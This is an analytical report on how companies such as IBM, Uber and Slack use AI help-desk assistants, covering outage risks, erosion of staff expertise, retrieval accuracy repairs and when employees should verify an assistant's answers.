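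If an outage lasts two weeks, many of the questions that could wait will have become urgent, and the firm will need most of the 22 people back. They may have left, or may have forgotten policies or missed changes to them while doing other work. Even the specialists may be slow at routine questions they no longer see. If each can answer only 20 of those a day instead of 40, the urgent ones alone will take 2.4 people. IBM makes about 7,000 pages of policy available through AskHR, and without its search, a person would need to know where to look for the right one.

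During an outage, the number of questions that reach people rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − containment rate). That factor is about seven at AskIT's 86% and almost seventeen at AskHR's 94%. Raising containment from 94% to 97% doubles it to 33. As the assistant keeps more questions away from people, a cost-conscious firm will keep a smaller help desk, and an outage will multiply that desk's workload by more.

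This assumes that employees can reach the desk. If the assistant is also the only way to contact a specialist, an outage blocks hard questions as well as easy ones, and the three experts may have nothing to do while employees look for a phone number. IBM's published accounts don't cover what employees should do if AskHR goes down. An emergency number that works without the assistant would cost little, but employees would need to know it existed.

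### What became of the HR staff

Chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote in April 2023 that AI had reduced the number of HR professionals doing manual work from 700 to fewer than 50, as Fortune (2023) reported that June. Some of the others may have moved to different work rather than lost their jobs. In an interview covered by Fortune (2023) on 1 May, Krishna said IBM would suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as HR. About 26,000 people worked in these functions, and he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or roughly 7,800 jobs, within five years. Part of the reduction would come from not replacing people who left.

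Two years later, Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees. *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople. According to SHRM, IBM did not specify when it cut the HR jobs, so the cuts can't be matched to changes in the satisfaction score.

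HRKatha and other outlets published a more dramatic version online, in which IBM laid off nearly 8,000 people, most of them in HR, then quietly rehired after finding that the chatbot couldn't do their work. This conflicts with Krishna's figure of several hundred, and the number appears to be his 2023 forecast of 7,800 jobs, misreported as layoffs that had already happened. There is no good evidence that IBM brought back the HR staff it had cut.

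However, IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, as IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* reports. LaMoreaux warned that without new entrants "the well simply dries up" within three to five years. According to Fore (2026), in *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*, she argues that a firm that stops hiring juniors will later run short of mid-level managers, and that people hired from competitors cost more and take longer to learn how the company works. The plan covers many kinds of job, and IBM hasn't said how many will be in HR. It came months after the company announced layoffs affecting a low single-digit percentage of its workforce.

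In her 2025 speech, LaMoreaux said she needed more entry-level HR staff than before AskHR, but for different work. They train to answer complex questions, or talk to employees who have had a bad experience with the assistant. PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* adds that they correct the chatbots' output. Making these corrections could be good training, because it shows newcomers where the policies are unclear and where the assistant goes wrong. But they will have fewer simple questions to learn from, so they will need somebody experienced to teach them how to recognise a right answer.

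IBM appears to have published nothing on whether its own HR department lost expertise after 2018. The nearest thing is a survey by IBM (2026) of 1,500 HR chiefs and 8,800 employees at many organizations. Of the employees, 60% worried about skill erosion, and three-quarters of those said AI had already eroded at least some of their skills. These figures reflect employees' opinions of their own abilities, and there are no separate results for IBM.

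The evidence on whether IBM is losing HR knowledge is mixed. Its specialists still receive difficult cases every day, which should keep them in practice, and LaMoreaux tells HR leaders to "double down" on expertise in their field. But hundreds of people who used to do routine HR work no longer do it, and first-line managers lost the HR partners who knew their teams. An HR partner who met the same manager every week might have noticed that three people on one team had asked about leave in a month. Now someone would have to look for that pattern in AskHR's records.

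## Support agents during outages of their AI tool

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used occasional crashes of an AI tool to test whether customer-support agents (people, not AI agents) had learned from the tool or only relied on it. The agents' job was much like working on an internal service desk, except that the questions came from customers rather than colleagues. IBM, by contrast, has published nothing on how its HR staff manage when AskHR is down.

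### How the company introduced the tool

The agents worked, directly or through contractors, for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most were in the Philippines. They answered technical questions by chat, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong. The study covers 3 million chats between September 2019 and June 2021 by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the tool.

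The tool's vendor had trained a version of OpenAI's GPT on the company's past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to internal documents. The suggestions were visible only to the agent, who could send, edit or ignore them. When the tool had too little training data for a problem, it suggested nothing. This was the first of the three arrangements described earlier, in which the assistant helps a person who still reads every question.

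After a small pilot in August 2020, the company introduced the tool mainly that autumn and winter. The vendor had only two people to run the three-hour training sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to the same session, because customers would have had to wait. In an average team, the share of agents with the tool rose from 5% in October to about 70% in January.

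This meant that people doing the same job in the same office got the tool at different times. The researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet, using a model that, in simplified form, is:

Issues resolved per hour = the agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of time in the job + gain from the tool

The first three terms separate the tool's effect from the effects of an agent's talent, a quiet month or ordinary experience. With the tool, agents resolved an estimated 0.30 more issues per hour, 15% above their earlier rate of 1.97. Other statistical methods gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.58, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved barely changed, but customers' requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%.

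### Novices gained most

| Agents when they got the tool | Extra issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Least skilled fifth | 0.53 |
| Most skilled fifth | 0.02 |
| Less than a month in the job | 0.71 |
| More than a year in the job | 0.03 |

The researchers measured skill by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled agents became no more productive, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the tool's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of thinking of a better one.

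The tool also saved more time on problems an agent had rarely seen (about 15%) than on those the agent saw most often (10%). An outage might therefore slow agents most on unfamiliar problems, but the outage analysis doesn't separate these from familiar ones.

### What happened when the suggestions stopped

A novice who resolves more issues with the tool may have learned how to solve them or may just be pasting in good replies. An outage can help show which. When the suggestions stop, agents who only pasted should return to their speed from before the tool, agents whose own skills have eroded should be slower than that, and agents who have learned should stay faster.

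Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. One morning in September 2020, for example, an engineer at the vendor crashed the system with a load test, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The researchers used the vendor's records to find the largest outages. They compared chat lengths during those outages with chat lengths before agents got the tool, again adjusting for the agent, the month and time in the job.

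When the tool was working, chats became 10–15% shorter almost immediately and stayed that way. During outages, agents who had used the tool for a month were hardly faster than before they got it. Those who had used it for about three months were still faster, so they had apparently kept some of the gain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then divided the agents by how many suggestions they had followed in their first month. The top third had followed just over half, and the bottom third less than a fifth. The agents who followed suggestions closely became faster during outages, while the others showed no such improvement. The researchers attribute this to agents seeing how customers react when they try a suggestion. Someone who never tries asking more questions at the start, for example, won't discover that it leads to a quicker diagnosis. Weekly coaching was less useful for this, since managers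 could review only a few chats and often just told people to be quicker.

The detailed estimates are less tidy. The table gives every third one, in minutes, with 95% margins of error. An average chat took about 42 minutes before the tool was introduced. The paper doesn't label the time periods, but they are probably weeks, because the data end less than a year after the main rollout began.

| Weeks with the tool | Tool working | Outage, all agents | Outage, followed suggestions closely | Outage, rarely followed them |
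|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1 ± 0.5 | −3.5 ± 7.3 | −5.2 ± 7.3 | +9.4 ± 7.0 |
| 3 | −4.4 ± 0.7 | −2.9 ± 5.2 | −2.7 ± 7.7 | +6.0 ± 8.0 |
| 6 | −4.3 ± 0.8 | −7.8 ± 3.6 | −8.6 ± 4.2 | −2.3 ± 6.2 |
| 9 | −3.6 ± 0.9 | −8.7 ± 3.3 | −8.8 ± 3.8 | +0.3 ± 10.1 |
| 12 | −3.5 ± 1.0 | −2.0 ± 5.9 | −4.6 ± 8.3 | −8.9 ± 6.9 |

The best evidence of learning comes from weeks 6 to 11, when all six estimates for agents as a whole show shorter chats. At 12 weeks, the estimate is too imprecise to show a gain. The difference between the two groups of agents is also less certain than the researchers' summary implies, because those who rarely followed suggestions were clearly faster in weeks 8 and 12.

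### Reasons to doubt the outage result

Agents seem to have saved more time during outages than when the tool was working. If they had only kept part of the tool's benefit, we would expect them to have saved less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that outages were rare and not necessarily random, so the chats during them may have differed from the usual ones. If an outage happened when customers mostly had simple questions, agents would look faster than they were.

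Agents who had signed in before a crash could sometimes keep getting the tool's suggestions, so some of the chats counted as outage chats may have had its help.

The agents who followed suggestions closely had already shortened their chats by about three minutes over the nine weeks before they got the tool. If that trend had continued, it would account for about three of the nine and a half minutes they had cut from their chats by week 7. The researchers didn't assign anyone to follow suggestions, so these agents may have been keener or quicker learners from the start.

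The analysis measures only how long chats lasted, which is its biggest limitation. The company recorded resolution rates by month, so we can't tell whether agents solved as many problems during an outage. A chat may be short because the agent has learned to diagnose the fault, or because the agent gave a wrong answer or told the customer to try again later.

Even so, the results are some evidence against a large loss of skill among these agents. If they had lost much of their skill, their chats should have become longer during outages, unless they were giving up on customers. None of the 13 estimates for agents as a whole shows a clear increase in chat length.

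### The agents kept practising

These agents were unlikely to forget how to run a chat because they got far more practice than people who hand over a task completely, such as AccComp's accountants. They answered customers all day, got no suggestions in 30–40% of their chats, and on average followed only 38% of the suggestions they did get.

The outage result is therefore better evidence for giving experts a tool than for having a chatbot answer questions before they reach the experts, who could lose much of that practice. The tool also dates from 2020 and 2021. A current model could suggest a plausible reply in nearly every chat, which might teach agents more but leave them fewer problems to work out alone.

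The difference between the arrangements also affects staffing. The researchers calculate that the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours. If it had made that cut and an outage had then eliminated the whole productivity gain, the remaining agents would have been about 12% short of the needed capacity, a much smaller shortfall than the HR desk's in the earlier example.

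### Experts' answers as training data

The vendor trained the tool partly on chats by the best agents, so these agents were teaching their colleagues without being asked. They gained little from the tool themselves. Over time they followed its suggestions more often, at the same rate as everyone else, even though their own chats had become slightly worse.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this could eventually harm the tool. Suppose a software update stops some customers from paying their staff through one bank. The tool matches the problem to a similar old fault and suggests reconnecting the bank account, which works for about half of those customers. A top agent who investigates further may find the real cause, and the vendor can train the next version on that chat. If the agent just sends the suggestion, the vendor will have another example of the partial fix to train on, but no example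 of the full one.

The tool was designed to give no suggestions for entirely new problems, so agents had to find answers themselves. The risk is greater when the tool offers an adequate suggestion that only an expert could improve.

Pay made the problem worse. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and the bonuses usually depended on chats per hour and the share resolved. An agent who spent an extra half hour finding a better answer could lose money, while other agents and the vendor got most of the benefit. The researchers suggest paying people for what they contribute to training. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled staff review the tool's suggestions and write better ones.

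The researchers found no sign that the tool got worse during the study. The vendor updated it with new data up to once a month, so agents who joined later started with a newer version. Early, middle and late joiners improved by similar amounts in their first month.

This is reassuring about the first few months. But the newer versions presumably still relied heavily on chats from before the tool arrived, and an average over all chats could hide a decline on unusual problems. The company's products and its customers' questions were also fairly stable. When products change quickly, examples go out of date sooner, and the vendor depends more on experts for new ones.

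### Other people who lost access to AI

Newer studies of people who lose an AI tool have conflicting results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, calls the field evidence mixed. It contrasts the support agents with nearly 1,000 high-school students in an experiment. Unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor raised the students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their marks by 17% on a later exam taken without the tutor.

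*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, which corrected a flaw in the first, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had had access to the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked without it from the start.

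People who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the last three problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

This result seems to conflict with the support study, where the agents who followed the tool most closely seemed to learn most, but the tasks were different. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem skips the work that the test measures, while a support agent who sends a suggested question still has to read the customer's reply and decide what to do next, many times over several months. The fraction test also took place minutes after people lost the AI, in a session of about 15 minutes. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the drop may reflect annoyance or lower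 motivation rather than lost ability.

Two other experiments also point in different directions:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.
- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when participants answered questions about a task without the AI they had used to do it. Those with less education did modestly better than similar people who had never had it. They may simply have remembered what the AI had told them about that task.

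Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 cut off people who were already using it for work. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of novice software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced developers showed no significant change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied the same ban but concluded that ChatGPT didn't necessarily make less experienced developers more productive and could even reduce the quantity and quality of their work.

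Even if the 15.2% drop is right, it doesn't show that the novices had lost any skill, because people normally get less done when they lose a useful tool. To find skill erosion, researchers have to compare people's performance without the tool to their own performance before they had it, as the outage analysis does, or to the performance of similar people who never had it.

### Four days without language models

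None of these experiments shows what people do when they need help and the AI is unavailable. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea were asked to give up large language models for four consecutive working days. Participants wrote a diary entry when they felt the urge to use a model, at least five times a day, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

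Participants often didn't think first of asking another person, and they assumed others would find their questions tiring. One feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers people with easily looked-up questions. Some put tasks off until the study ended, gave them up or settled for lower quality. The junior developer among them admitted to being "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and blamed the habit of copying code to and from the model without understanding it.

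Some participants turned to other people, and two found them more helpful than the models. Several also understood their work better and felt more pride in it when they did it themselves. Oh and colleagues see the difficulties as signs that participants had arranged their work around constant help, not necessarily that their skills had declined.

The study did not measure performance, and the researchers had chosen participants who depended heavily on language models. Six of the ten were students, and the others included a DJ and a private English teacher, so the study is weak evidence about firms with a staffed help channel. Participants also knew they would get the models back after four days, so they could easily postpone tasks, which an employee with a payroll deadline during an outage can't do. But if employees hesitate to ask people as these participants did, a firm could retain its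 experts and keep them in practice, and few employees might still contact them when the assistant fails.

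## Uber's Genie in engineering help channels

Genie is an assistant that answers questions in Uber's help channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee who is unhappy with its answer can press a button to call an engineer. Uber's engineers have described in unusual detail how Genie works, including a test that it failed.

### Why Uber built it

People ask about 45,000 questions a month in Uber's engineering help channels (Zhu, Fu and Li, 2024, *Genie*). Each team has an engineer on call to answer them, much like the Ministry of Justice's Hammer. The engineer often has to ask for more details, and the employee may wait several times before getting an answer. Many of the answers were already in Uber's wiki or its internal version of Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, but employees had trouble finding them and kept asking the same questions.

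Genie's builders work on Michelangelo, Uber's machine-learning platform, which has its own busy help channel. They considered fine-tuning, or training a language model further on good examples of questions and answers. They chose RAG because it didn't need such examples, so they could launch sooner.

### How Genie answers

A team that wants Genie in its channel chooses which documents Genie may use. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Daily, the engineers Paarth Chothani and Eduards Sidorovics said they first gave Genie the whole wiki, and its accuracy was "all over the place". The wiki might include, for example, a page about the Michelangelo platform that someone outside the Michelangelo team wrote years ago and never updated. Genie's accuracy therefore depends partly on someone who knows which pages to leave out. The team must also refresh Genie's copy of the documents,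 by hand or on a schedule, before Genie can use a correction.

When an employee posts a question, a form can ask for details such as the product involved and how to reproduce the problem. Genie's software finds relevant passages and sends them to the language model with their web addresses. The model has instructions to answer only from those passages and to cite them. The employee can then respond with one of four buttons:

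- Resolved: the answer solved the problem
- Helpful: the answer helped, but the employee needs more
- Not Helpful: the answer was wrong or irrelevant
- Not Relevant: the employee needs a person for something Genie can't do, such as reviewing code

The employee can also ask a follow-up question or escalate to the engineer on call. Some teams tried a stricter version in which Genie always answered first and engineers joined only when an employee asked for them.

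### What the 2024 results measure

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Genie spread to 154 channels and answered more than 70,000 questions. If employees asked 45,000 questions a month throughout, Genie answered about one in eight. Zhu and colleagues also report a "helpfulness rate" of 48.9% and estimate that Genie saved 13,000 engineering hours. Uber hasn't published enough for anyone else to recalculate either figure.

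Chothani said the helpfulness rate counts both questions that Genie resolved and those where it only pointed the user in the right direction. Uber hasn't said how many of each there were, or whether the rate is a share of all answers or only of those that users rated. Few users leave feedback, so some channels made it compulsory.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that employees ask Genie 1,000 questions and rate 200 of the answers: 40 Resolved, 58 Helpful, 72 Not Helpful and 30 Not Relevant. If Resolved and Helpful both count as success, Genie helped with 49% of the rated questions. The rate rises to 58% if Uber excludes the 30 Not Relevant questions, which Genie was never meant to handle, but falls to 20% if only Resolved counts as success. The quality of the 800 unrated answers is unknown.

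The rate can also fall without Genie getting worse. Chothani said users' expectations had risen so quickly that an answer they would have found helpful six months earlier no longer seemed helpful.

To convert the ratings into hours, the team used what Chothani called "some creative math". The estimate is about 11 minutes per question, or 23 minutes per helpful answer if the 48.9% applies to all questions. Such savings are plausible when the alternative is several rounds of messages with an engineer. But Uber hasn't said whether it counted the employee's time, the engineer's or both, or whether it subtracted time lost to bad answers. If each of the roughly 36,000 unhelpful answers wasted five minutes and Uber didn't subtract that time, the real saving was closer to 10,000 hours.

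Slack did allow for such losses when it estimated the savings from its own AI tools. Slack's *Empowering Engineers with AI* describes a bot that answers questions in more than 25 internal channels and saves an estimated 3,000 hours or more a year. Slack estimates that all its AI tools together save over 10,000 hours, and says this total accounts for time lost to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which occur in about 30% of interactions by its estimate. It doesn't say how many hours it subtracted.

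Users gave five stars to 30% of their interactions with Slack's bot. This can't be compared directly with Uber's 48.9% for Genie, which includes partial help. Slack's bot can identify posts that need a person before it replies, because it first sorts each post into one of six categories, including requests for a person to do something and for code review. Genie relied on employees to press Not Relevant after it had replied, though its builders were experimenting with detecting what the employee wanted.

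### Genie fails a test on security and privacy

Users' ratings are an especially poor guide to whether an answer is correct when the question is about a rule. An engineer who asks how long a team may keep customer data doesn't know the answer, so they may click Resolved on a wrong one.

Before Uber put Genie in all its security and privacy channels, subject-matter experts tested it. *Enhanced Agentic-RAG* (Chakraborty, Settles and Raghavendra, 2025) reports that the experts wrote more than 100 questions, based on their long experience of what engineers ask, and Genie had to answer them from more than 40 policy documents. Many of its answers were incomplete or inaccurate, or lacked details that were in the documents, and the experts judged the answers not good enough for a wide release.

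Genie's developers then tried to improve it, but the experts often needed weeks to assess a change. Many changes helped only slightly, and accuracy eventually stopped improving.

### How Uber repaired Genie's answers

For example, things could go wrong if an engineer asked, "How long can we keep trip logs, and can we share them with the Brazil office?" and the time limit was in a table with a row for each data type and a column for each region.

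Uber's policies were PDFs, and some had tables more than five pages long, with cells nested inside other cells. The software that extracted the text often lost this layout. It might put "90 days" on its own line, with nothing to show that this applied to trip logs in Europe. A search for trip logs would then probably miss the figure, and a language model that did receive it would lack the context to interpret it.

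The developers tried several PDF readers, but none worked for every document. They moved the policies to Google Docs and wrote their own extraction program. A language model now rewrites each table in a plain format that keeps the rows and columns together, and a label prevents the software from splitting the table into chunks. The software also adds a short summary and keywords to each table to make it easier to find. It makes similar additions to other text, including questions that each chunk can answer.

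These additions make searching easier, but no policy expert wrote them. If the model copies "90 days" into the row for payment records, Genie could give a wrong answer and still cite the right document.

The developers also changed what happens after someone asks a question:

1. A language model rewrites the question if it is vague, and splits a complicated one into parts. The trip-log question becomes one about storage and one about sharing.
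2. Another step uses the documents' titles, summaries and question lists to choose the policies most likely to contain the answer. Uber's rules can differ slightly between regions and groups of staff, so a passage from the wrong policy may look almost identical to the right one.
3. Two retrievers search the chosen policies. One compares vectors, as before. The new one uses BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It can find an exact term, such as the name of a data category, that a search by meaning might miss.
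4. The software combines the results, removes duplicates and puts the passages back in their original order, so that an exception follows the rule it modifies.
5. The language model writes the answer from these passages and from both the original and the rewritten questions.

If the second step leaves out the policy on sharing data with Brazil, the two retrievers can't find it, because they search only the chosen documents.

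The developers automated the grading, which cut the time needed to test such changes from weeks to minutes. The experts had to provide good answers, or feedback on Genie's answers, only once. After each change, Genie answers all the test questions again, and a language model compares the new answers with the experts' responses, scores them from 0 to 5 and explains the scores.

The judge also receives passages found by the latest version of Genie's search. These help it with specialized subjects, but if the search picks the wrong region's policy, the judge gets the wrong policy too. If the expert's answer is detailed and up to date, it should expose the mistake. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how often the judge agreed with the experts.

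### Why the gains don't reveal the error rate

Uber reports that the share of acceptable answers rose by a relative 27% and that incorrect advice fell by a relative 60%. It doesn't give the rates before or after. The table shows three hypothetical sets of results for 1,000 questions that all match Uber's figures. Answers in the last column are neither acceptable nor incorrect, for example because they are incomplete.

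| Starting point | Acceptable, before and after | Incorrect, before and after | Neither, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 400 → 508 | 500 → 200 | 100 → 292 |
| Middling | 600 → 762 | 300 → 120 | 100 → 118 |
| Good | 700 → 889 | 100 → 40 | 200 → 71 |

After the repairs, one answer in five is still wrong in the first case, and one in 25 in the last. A security team might accept one wrong answer in 25 for routine questions, but surely not one in five.

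Uber's figures imply that at most 79% of answers were acceptable before the repairs and at most 40% were incorrect afterwards, because neither share could exceed 100% at any point. The final error rate could be almost anywhere below 40%.

Even the exact error rate on this test would be only a rough guide. If 8 out of 100 answers were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 4% to 15%. The developers also reused the same questions to test successive changes, so they may have fixed problems specific to those questions. They don't mention a separate set of unseen questions or say how much each fix contributed.

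Chakraborty and colleagues say they aimed for "near-human precision", but they report no human error rate to compare with Genie's. The test used experts' answers as the standard, so it couldn't measure how often an on-call engineer would have got the same questions wrong.

Uber says the repaired Genie was ready for use in multiple security and privacy channels and measurably reduced the experts' workload, but gives no figure for the reduction.

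### Where Uber still needed experts

Uber's staff contributed to Genie at every stage, though some of the work was needed far less often than the rest.

| Task | What Uber's staff did | When the work comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Wrote them and chose which ones Genie could use | Whenever a system or policy changes |
| Test questions | Wrote more than 100 | When employees start asking new kinds of question |
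| Reference answers | Wrote answers or corrected Genie's | When the right answer changes |
| Judging | Assessed Genie's answers, often over weeks | Rarely, if they trust the automated judge |
| Escalations | Answered what Genie couldn't | Every day |

Experts probably get their best practice from escalations, which involve real problems and keep coming. The experts who wrote the test questions knew what to ask from years of handling enquiries. If Genie takes most of the common questions, their successors will have less of that experience when Uber needs a new test. They could read Genie's records to learn what people ask, but would still need to work out the right answers.

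Genie can also help experts find mistakes in their documentation. Chothani recalled that it once gave answers about Michelangelo that surprised the platform's team. Because somebody on the team knew enough to notice the answers were odd, the team discovered that parts of its documentation were out of date and contradicted each other, and cleaned it up.

Uber also built a tool to look for such gaps. A language model reads the questions Genie answered badly and suggests what is missing from the documentation, such as instructions for debugging a particular process. Sidorovics said the model can't supply the instructions because it doesn't have the internal knowledge. *Uber's GenAI Oncall Co-Pilot Journey*, a conference slide deck by Chothani, Marcott and Sidorovics (2024), calls the involvement of partner teams "critical" to Genie's accuracy.

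### Repairs need the knowledge that AI use may wear away

When Uber repaired Genie, it still had experts who had spent years answering the questions themselves. Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue in *Fading Memories* that such repairs can become harder the longer a firm relies on AI. Their theory concerns machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from past data. As conditions change, those patterns no longer fit (model drift), and people have to repair the system.

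*The AI knowledge trap*, a University of Passau press release (Haimerl, 2026), uses factory quality control to explain the cycle. When an AI system inspects the products, experienced inspectors practise less, forget what they knew or leave, and new employees learn less than their predecessors did. Once the system goes out of date, someone has to collect new training data, check whether the model still uses the right variables and decide which of its predictions are wrong. If the remaining staff do this badly, the system gets worse. Employees who believe its mistakes may learn them, so the next update relies on poorer knowledge.

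Unlike the factory system, Genie doesn't require its developers to retrain a language model each time Uber changes a rule. For example, if Uber cuts the storage limit for trip logs from 90 days to 30, somebody edits the policy, Genie's software refreshes its copy overnight, and the next employee who asks gets the new limit. But unless an expert also updates the reference answer, the automated judge may give Genie's correct answer a lower score.

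Unlike a policy change, which its author knows about, troubleshooting advice can go out of date without anyone deciding to change it. For example, restarting a job may no longer clear a certain error after a software update. Somebody has to discover this, as Xerox's technicians did when a new circuit board changed the meaning of code E053.

Slack's bot has one advantage here because it can search earlier posts in the help channel as well as formal documentation. If an engineer explains the new fix there on Monday, the bot may be able to repeat it on Tuesday. But if people post fewer answers because the bot handles most questions, it will have fewer recent answers to search, and the old advice about restarting the job will still be in the channel.

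Gerlach and Lange contrast machine learning with older rule-based software, which they see as a stable store of knowledge. But the Finnish accountants lost their skill while using a rule-based program that worked well, which complicates this contrast.

AI may also take over some of the repairs. In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (August 2026), Uber reports that AI agents now sort on-call alerts and debug incoming bugs, while people review their work and handle escalations. An agent that finds out why restarting the job no longer works could probably also correct the help page. It would be less useful when the answer depends on a decision that isn't in the code or logs, such as how much legal risk Uber will accept to keep customer data longer. The need for people to make repairs is therefore likely to shrink faster for technical faults than for policy.

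*Fading Memories* combines earlier research into a theory and has no new data, so it can't show how fast expertise declines or how many firms are in the cycle. Uber's experience with Genie doesn't answer these questions either. Uber has published its experts' assessment of Genie, but apparently no measure of whether those experts know less than they did in 2023.

### Genie in 2026

The most recent account of Genie in use comes from someone whom Uber had just laid off from its advertising business. IT之家's *优步全球范围裁员 10%，被裁员工称 AI 已大举渗透日常工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story from September, quotes the former employee, who said that Genie had taken over much of the guidance managers used to give. The former employee added that colleagues who knew an answer would still reply, but the AI usually answered.

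This is the experience of one person who had just lost a job, but it suggests that Genie had spread beyond engineering and that people in at least some channels still answered alongside it. In those channels, colleagues could correct a bad answer without waiting for an escalation.

Uber laid off about 3,300 people that month, roughly 10% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the main aim was to reduce layers of management, and did not give AI as a reason. The layoffs could still weaken the fallback for employees who took their questions to Genie instead of their managers. If some of those managers have left, there are fewer people to ask when Genie is wrong.

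Uber doesn't seem to have published newer figures on Genie's accuracy. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that Uber was also giving more than 30,000 employees ChatGPT Work, an AI agent that connects to Slack, Google Drive and other workplace tools. In Genie's early days, giving it the whole wiki made its answers less accurate. Newer models may be better at recognizing an outdated page, but ChatGPT Work may still find documents that a team deliberately kept away from Genie. Employees can also ask ChatGPT Work a question without posting in a help channel, so the engineer on call may never know that anyone needed help.

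## When an employee has good reason to doubt the assistant

An employee who gets an answer from AskHR or Genie can act on it, check it first, or leave the task until somebody confirms it. The choice depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as how likely the answer is to be wrong. An employee may reasonably try an answer that is quite likely to be wrong if a mistake would be easy to fix, but may need to check even a fairly reliable one if the consequences would be serious.

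### A rule for checking

A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the share of errors the check would catch, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the time or money spent on the check. L and c must be in the same units, such as hours of work.

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the assistant which tax code to use for 200 invoices. The answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, in which case somebody will spend eight hours correcting the invoices. A colleague who knows the tax codes would catch nine errors out of ten. Asking that colleague to check the answer would therefore avoid an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 8 = 0.72 hours of correction work, or about 43 minutes.

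If asking the colleague takes ten minutes, the clerk should ask, even if the colleague loses ten minutes too. But suppose the firm has closed its tax desk, and the clerk would need two hours to work out the code from the tax rules. The check is then not worth the time, so the clerk should use the assistant's answer, even though it is no more reliable than before.

| Expected cost in minutes | Colleague available | Desk closed |
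|---|---|---|
| Use the code without checking | 48 | 48 |
| Check first | 15 | 125 |

The first row is p × L. The second is the cost of the check plus the expected loss from errors it misses.

The clerk could also refuse to process the invoices until somebody confirms the code. With the desk closed, this makes sense only if the delay would waste less than 48 minutes of work. A better option might be to process 20 invoices first and see whether any are returned, because correcting 20 would take less than an hour.

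By the same numbers, the assistant would be wrong about ten times in 100 such questions. With the desk open, checking would take 33 hours of the clerks' and the colleague's time and let one error through, for a total of about 41 hours including the time to fix that error. If the desk were closed, all ten errors would get through and take 80 hours to fix. But most questions matter much less than this one. If a mistake would take only half an hour to fix, checking would save less than three minutes of repair time on average, and few employees could get an expert's attention that quickly.

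### What a cited source can reveal

Opening the document an assistant cites is usually the easiest way to check an answer, but it catches only some kinds of error. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study of AI legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or if its source doesn't support it.

One of the tools, from the legal publisher Westlaw, cited a US Supreme Court case for a rule when the court had held the opposite. Anyone who read the case carefully could find the error. A mistake by LexisNexis's tool was harder to catch. Asked about abortion law, it gave a legal standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and linked to a real case that described the standard and that no court had overturned. Because the case supported the answer, a reader would have needed to know about the 2022 ruling to spot the mistake.

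A missing document can be just as misleading. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much money a company raised in December 2018. The software found documents about the company in 2018 but none about fundraising, and the model's answer was that the company had raised no money that month. Anyone who checked those documents would also find no mention of fundraising and might take this as confirmation.

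| What went wrong | Does reading the cited source reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The link is invented | Yes |
| The assistant misread the source | Yes, if the reader understands the subject |
| The source is out of date | Only if the page has a date or a warning |
| An exception is in another document | Rarely |
| No document covers the question | Only if the reader notices that the source doesn't address it |

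Software can make the first two errors rarer and easier to spot. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot of an assistant at the financial data company Bloomberg, in which 55 employees asked about 4,000 questions. The assistant sometimes invented links or cited real documents that didn't contain what it said. Even when it cited the right document, employees could struggle to find the relevant passage.

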